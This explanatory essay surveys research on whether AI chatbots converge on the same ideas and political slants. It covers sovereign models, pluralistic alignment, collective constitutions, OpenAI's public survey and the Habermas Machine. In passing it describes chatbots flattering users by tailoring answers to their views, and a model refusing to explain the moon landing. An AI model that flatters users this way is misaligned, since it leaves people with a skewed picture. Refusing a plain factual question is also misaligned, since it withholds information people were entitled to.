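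Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more broadly whether different companies' models come up with the same ideas. They took 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They used an embedding model to score how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning practically identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

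China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Both described a range of iPhone cases with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less diversity than people expect. They don't know the cause, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train their models on text from other models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret without a better comparison. Random pairs of answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues themselves call only a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas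 in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. But neither study collected answers from people. If a thousand people wrote metaphors about time, many would probably also call it a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues put that request to 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The rest varied, comparing time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many other things. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so users can get some of the missing diversity from the models they already have if they think to ask for it.

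None of this measures political values. Two chatbots could both call time a river yet disagree about the minimum wage, or write very different letters with the same political slant. The audits and editing experiments are better evidence about political values, and they suggest that the slants of today's most popular models wouldn't offset each other.

### National models

Some governments want a "sovereign" model, built or controlled by their own country, so that they don't depend on foreign companies. This would make the world's models more diverse if each one reflected the ideology of its developers' country, but the Swedish audit found little sign of this. If Jiang and colleagues are right that models learn from each other's output, a sovereign model trained partly on text from an American chatbot may pick up that chatbot's habits.

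National models could also make the world more diverse without giving anybody more choice. Suppose ten countries each permit only their own model, and the models' positions on some issue are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The variance is 825, far higher than in any market described so far, but each citizen has access to only one slant, which her government has approved.

Koenig and Rone describe how deliberate values shaping leads to conflict within and between societies. In an earlier draft, they defined values signaling as openly recognising that systems embed values, which is broader than the pursuit of political gain. By that definition, a company that publishes its chatbot's constitution is also signaling.

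A government might shape a sovereign model by training it on the country's own books and newspapers, then tell voters that the model protects the national culture. The announcement could win votes even if the model's answers hardly differed from those of a foreign chatbot.

This matters for the free-press argument because people who choose a system for its slant need accurate information about that slant. A user who had read Grok's published instructions might have inferred that it leans right, but its one-sided answers in the Post's small test split fairly evenly between left and right.

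### Several viewpoints in one system

A single system can also represent more than one viewpoint. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. Suppose a resident asks, "Should the council raise the minimum wage to $15?", and a survey shows that 50% of residents want $15, 30% want to keep $12, 16% would prefer $13.50 and 4% want no minimum wage at all.

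A model with *Overton pluralism* gives every reasonable answer, so it would present the cases for $15, $12 and $13.50. The idea is much like Fisher and colleagues' reasonable pluralism, and its name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could decide which answers are reasonable by polling people and setting a threshold of support. The model would include the view of the residents who want no minimum wage if the threshold were 3%, but not if it were 10%.

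A model with *steerable pluralism* answers faithfully from whatever perspective somebody specifies. If asked to answer as a member of the restaurant association, it might say, "No. Many of us would have to cut our workers' hours." The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow. The model may also stereotype people, because some restaurant owners support the increase and an answer on behalf of "restaurant owners" may leave them out.

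A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 100 residents asked the question separately, about 50 would be told that the council should choose $15, 30 that it should keep $12, 16 that it should choose $13.50 and four that it should abolish the minimum wage. This is useful for predicting survey results but poorly suited to giving advice, because each resident gets one opinion at random. Taken together, the answers don't lean away from the residents' present views, but like a writing assistant tuned to public opinion, the model would keep favoring those views until somebody updated the survey. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a chatbot like ChatGPT should represent, since people all over the world use it.

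"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" presents early experiments and other research suggesting that the usual training methods make a model's answers less representative of the spread of views in a population. For example, if 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% prefer another, the trained model could give the first answer 95% of the time.

The same training may do less damage to Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that long answers usually include a few perspectives anyway. Developers can also train models for Overton pluralism directly. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, used several models to represent different communities and another model to summarise what they wrote. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several viewpoints.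 That removes the summariser, which could have favoured one community's views. But the single model still selects which views to include, and nobody can compare its answer with separate answers from the community models.

### The costs of personalisation

*Reflections and New Directions* also counts a chatbot that adapts to one person's values as steerably pluralistic. As with reflective neutrality, the chatbot risks flattering its user. If it adapts to the restaurant owner, it may start to mention his association's survey and leave out the economists' estimate. He would find the answers sensible, and nobody else would see them.

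So far, the measured effects of this kind of flattery are modest. ChatGPT's memory shifted its election answers only slightly towards users' parties, and the sycophantic chatbots that Conlon and Schwardmann tested did not make people's choices diverge. But those studies compared what people read or chose, and personalisation could also affect whether people understand each other.

*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) explores this possibility with a thought experiment. Maya lives in a near future where AI generates everything she reads and watches for her alone. Nobody else has heard of a novelist she loves, because the system invented him for her. Her colleagues' assistants draft their emails, and her own assistant rewrites them in the tone she likes. At lunch a colleague mentions a documentary about a disaster on Everest. Maya has watched one on the same subject, but she can't tell whether it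 was the same film and doesn't ask. In the evening she turns down a dinner invitation, partly because she has nothing to talk about that anyone else would have seen.

Sarkar argues that people in this situation would gradually lose the shared experiences that give words their meaning. An AI translator could hide the loss by keeping their conversations running smoothly. Suppose the organiser and the restaurant owner both say that wages should be "fair". If each has learned the word from stories that only they have seen, their assistants might produce a statement both can sign, even though they disagree about what it commits them to.

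The thought experiment describes what could happen if personalisation went as far as it can, but it contains no data on how likely that is. Sarkar also gives reasons to want some personalisation. An AI tutor that knew a person's blind spots could show her the evidence she tends to ignore, which a newspaper written for everyone can't do. People also need some private experience to develop their own views, so making everybody read the same things would do harm too. However, the company that decides when the tutor challenges a person may also profit from pleasing her.

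### A constitution written by the public

Personalisation lets each person choose a system's values alone, whereas Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to let a group choose them together. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because in a trial run such people had struggled with the task.

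The participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them from the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could propose any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that training couldn't carry out, which left 275 statements.

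To select principles, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups by voting pattern. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. For example, if 90% of a 700-member group and 40% of a 300-member group agreed with a statement, it would have 75% support overall but score only 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). The cutoff was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in each group. The researchers chose it because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

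*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers the objection, since neither group could outvote the other. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If 14% of each group opposed a principle, perhaps because they all spoke the same minority language, it would still pass with a score of 0.74. The scoring also excludes principles that divide the two groups, so the public's constitution settles few of the disputes people most want to win.

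About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. In a test for social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, including disability.

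On political opinions, the public's model agreed less with Americans of every political leaning, from very conservative to very liberal, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think it declined to give an opinion more often because the public had asked for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible". These participants used their influence over the model's values to ask for neutrality, and the model gave fewer opinions on politics, which may favor the stronger side. On questions of fact, the same request made the model more forthcoming. It explained why scientists think the moon landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

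Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model followed its principles, and they left the model to handle conflicts between those principles. For example, the public wanted answers that reflect all sides and answers that are clear and concise, but a chatbot that explains a wage dispute in 100 words can't fully satisfy both.

### OpenAI's survey

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts chosen by the company. They gave reasons for their rankings but didn't write principles. Another AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, so that the company could see where participants disagreed with its rules.

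People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the written rules, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. When a rule was vague, the model's rankings may have reflected what people usually like.

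Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may lack legitimacy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in.

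### A machine for finding agreement

The surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI collected people's views about AI. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used AI to help people agree about politics. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they discussed matters under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain.

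A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A simulated election using these predictions determines which statements the group sees. The group then ranks those statements, and each person writes a criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, and the group votes again.

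In one experiment, a member of each group also wrote a statement as a mediator and was promised a large bonus if the others preferred it. The group preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a small lead over people who had some training but weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. In later experiments, about two thirds of people preferred the version written after their criticisms over the first version.

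Groups were less divided after using the machine, whereas people who only read each other's opinions were not. The system fails the standard of neutrality of effect because its purpose is to change opinions. It is also built on the view that agreement is good, which a campaigner who wants the council to face a clear choice may reject. But the participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could criticise and vote on every one. When an "improve" button makes someone's post more enthusiastic, that person has no such opportunity.

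*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, examines whether the machine treats everyone fairly. At first it weighted majorities and minorities roughly by size, but after the criticisms it gave minorities extra weight. In a group split four to one, the dissenter would have had more than a fifth of the influence, which some people would call a distortion and others a safeguard.

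The essay also warns that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English. In the simulated election, the machine might cast such a person's vote for the wrong statement. She could partly correct the mistake when the group voted for real, but she could choose only among the statements the machine had shown her.

*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. The participants wrote their opinions and criticisms in private, so they could reach agreement without talking to each other. If the organiser and the restaurant owner had met instead, they might have agreed on less but learned more about each other's difficulties.

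### Who takes part, who asks and who decides

A random sample of 1,000 people can represent a country fairly well, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. OpenAI's sample was about that size but covered 19 countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of roughly 37 for each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of about 16 points, and OpenAI's included only people who could read English. A larger survey would reduce the error, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each country should get. If every person in the world counted equally, Swedes would have almost no say in how a chatbot talks to them about Swedish politics.

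The people who run an exercise also influence its results through the questions they ask. Anthropic's participants could put their own statements to a vote, so they had more control than OpenAI's, who mostly judged answers that the company had prepared. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to draft their questions, then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. If the model's drafts had left out a subject such as rents, the groups wouldn't have discussed it.

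None of these exercises forced a company to do what the public wanted. The public constitution governed an experimental model, and Anthropic kept the right to decide what its commercial models would follow. OpenAI was less willing to change rules with higher authority in its Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

OpenAI was cautious because the participants judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that seems harmless there may have different effects when hundreds of millions of people use the product. For example, most people might want a chatbot to write them a rousing letter to the council, but not want the council to receive 50,000 such letters from one campaign.

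A company could explain the problem to the participants and let them discuss it before they vote, as citizens' assemblies do. It could also promise in advance to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing. OpenAI has released the participants' responses, so outsiders can at least compare its changes with what they said.

OpenAI also suggests it might one day offer several sets of default rules, each reflecting a different value system. People in Sweden and India would then not have to agree on one constitution. But if supporters and opponents of the minimum wage each chose the defaults closest to their own views, the gap between their letters could grow, as it did with the two assistants.
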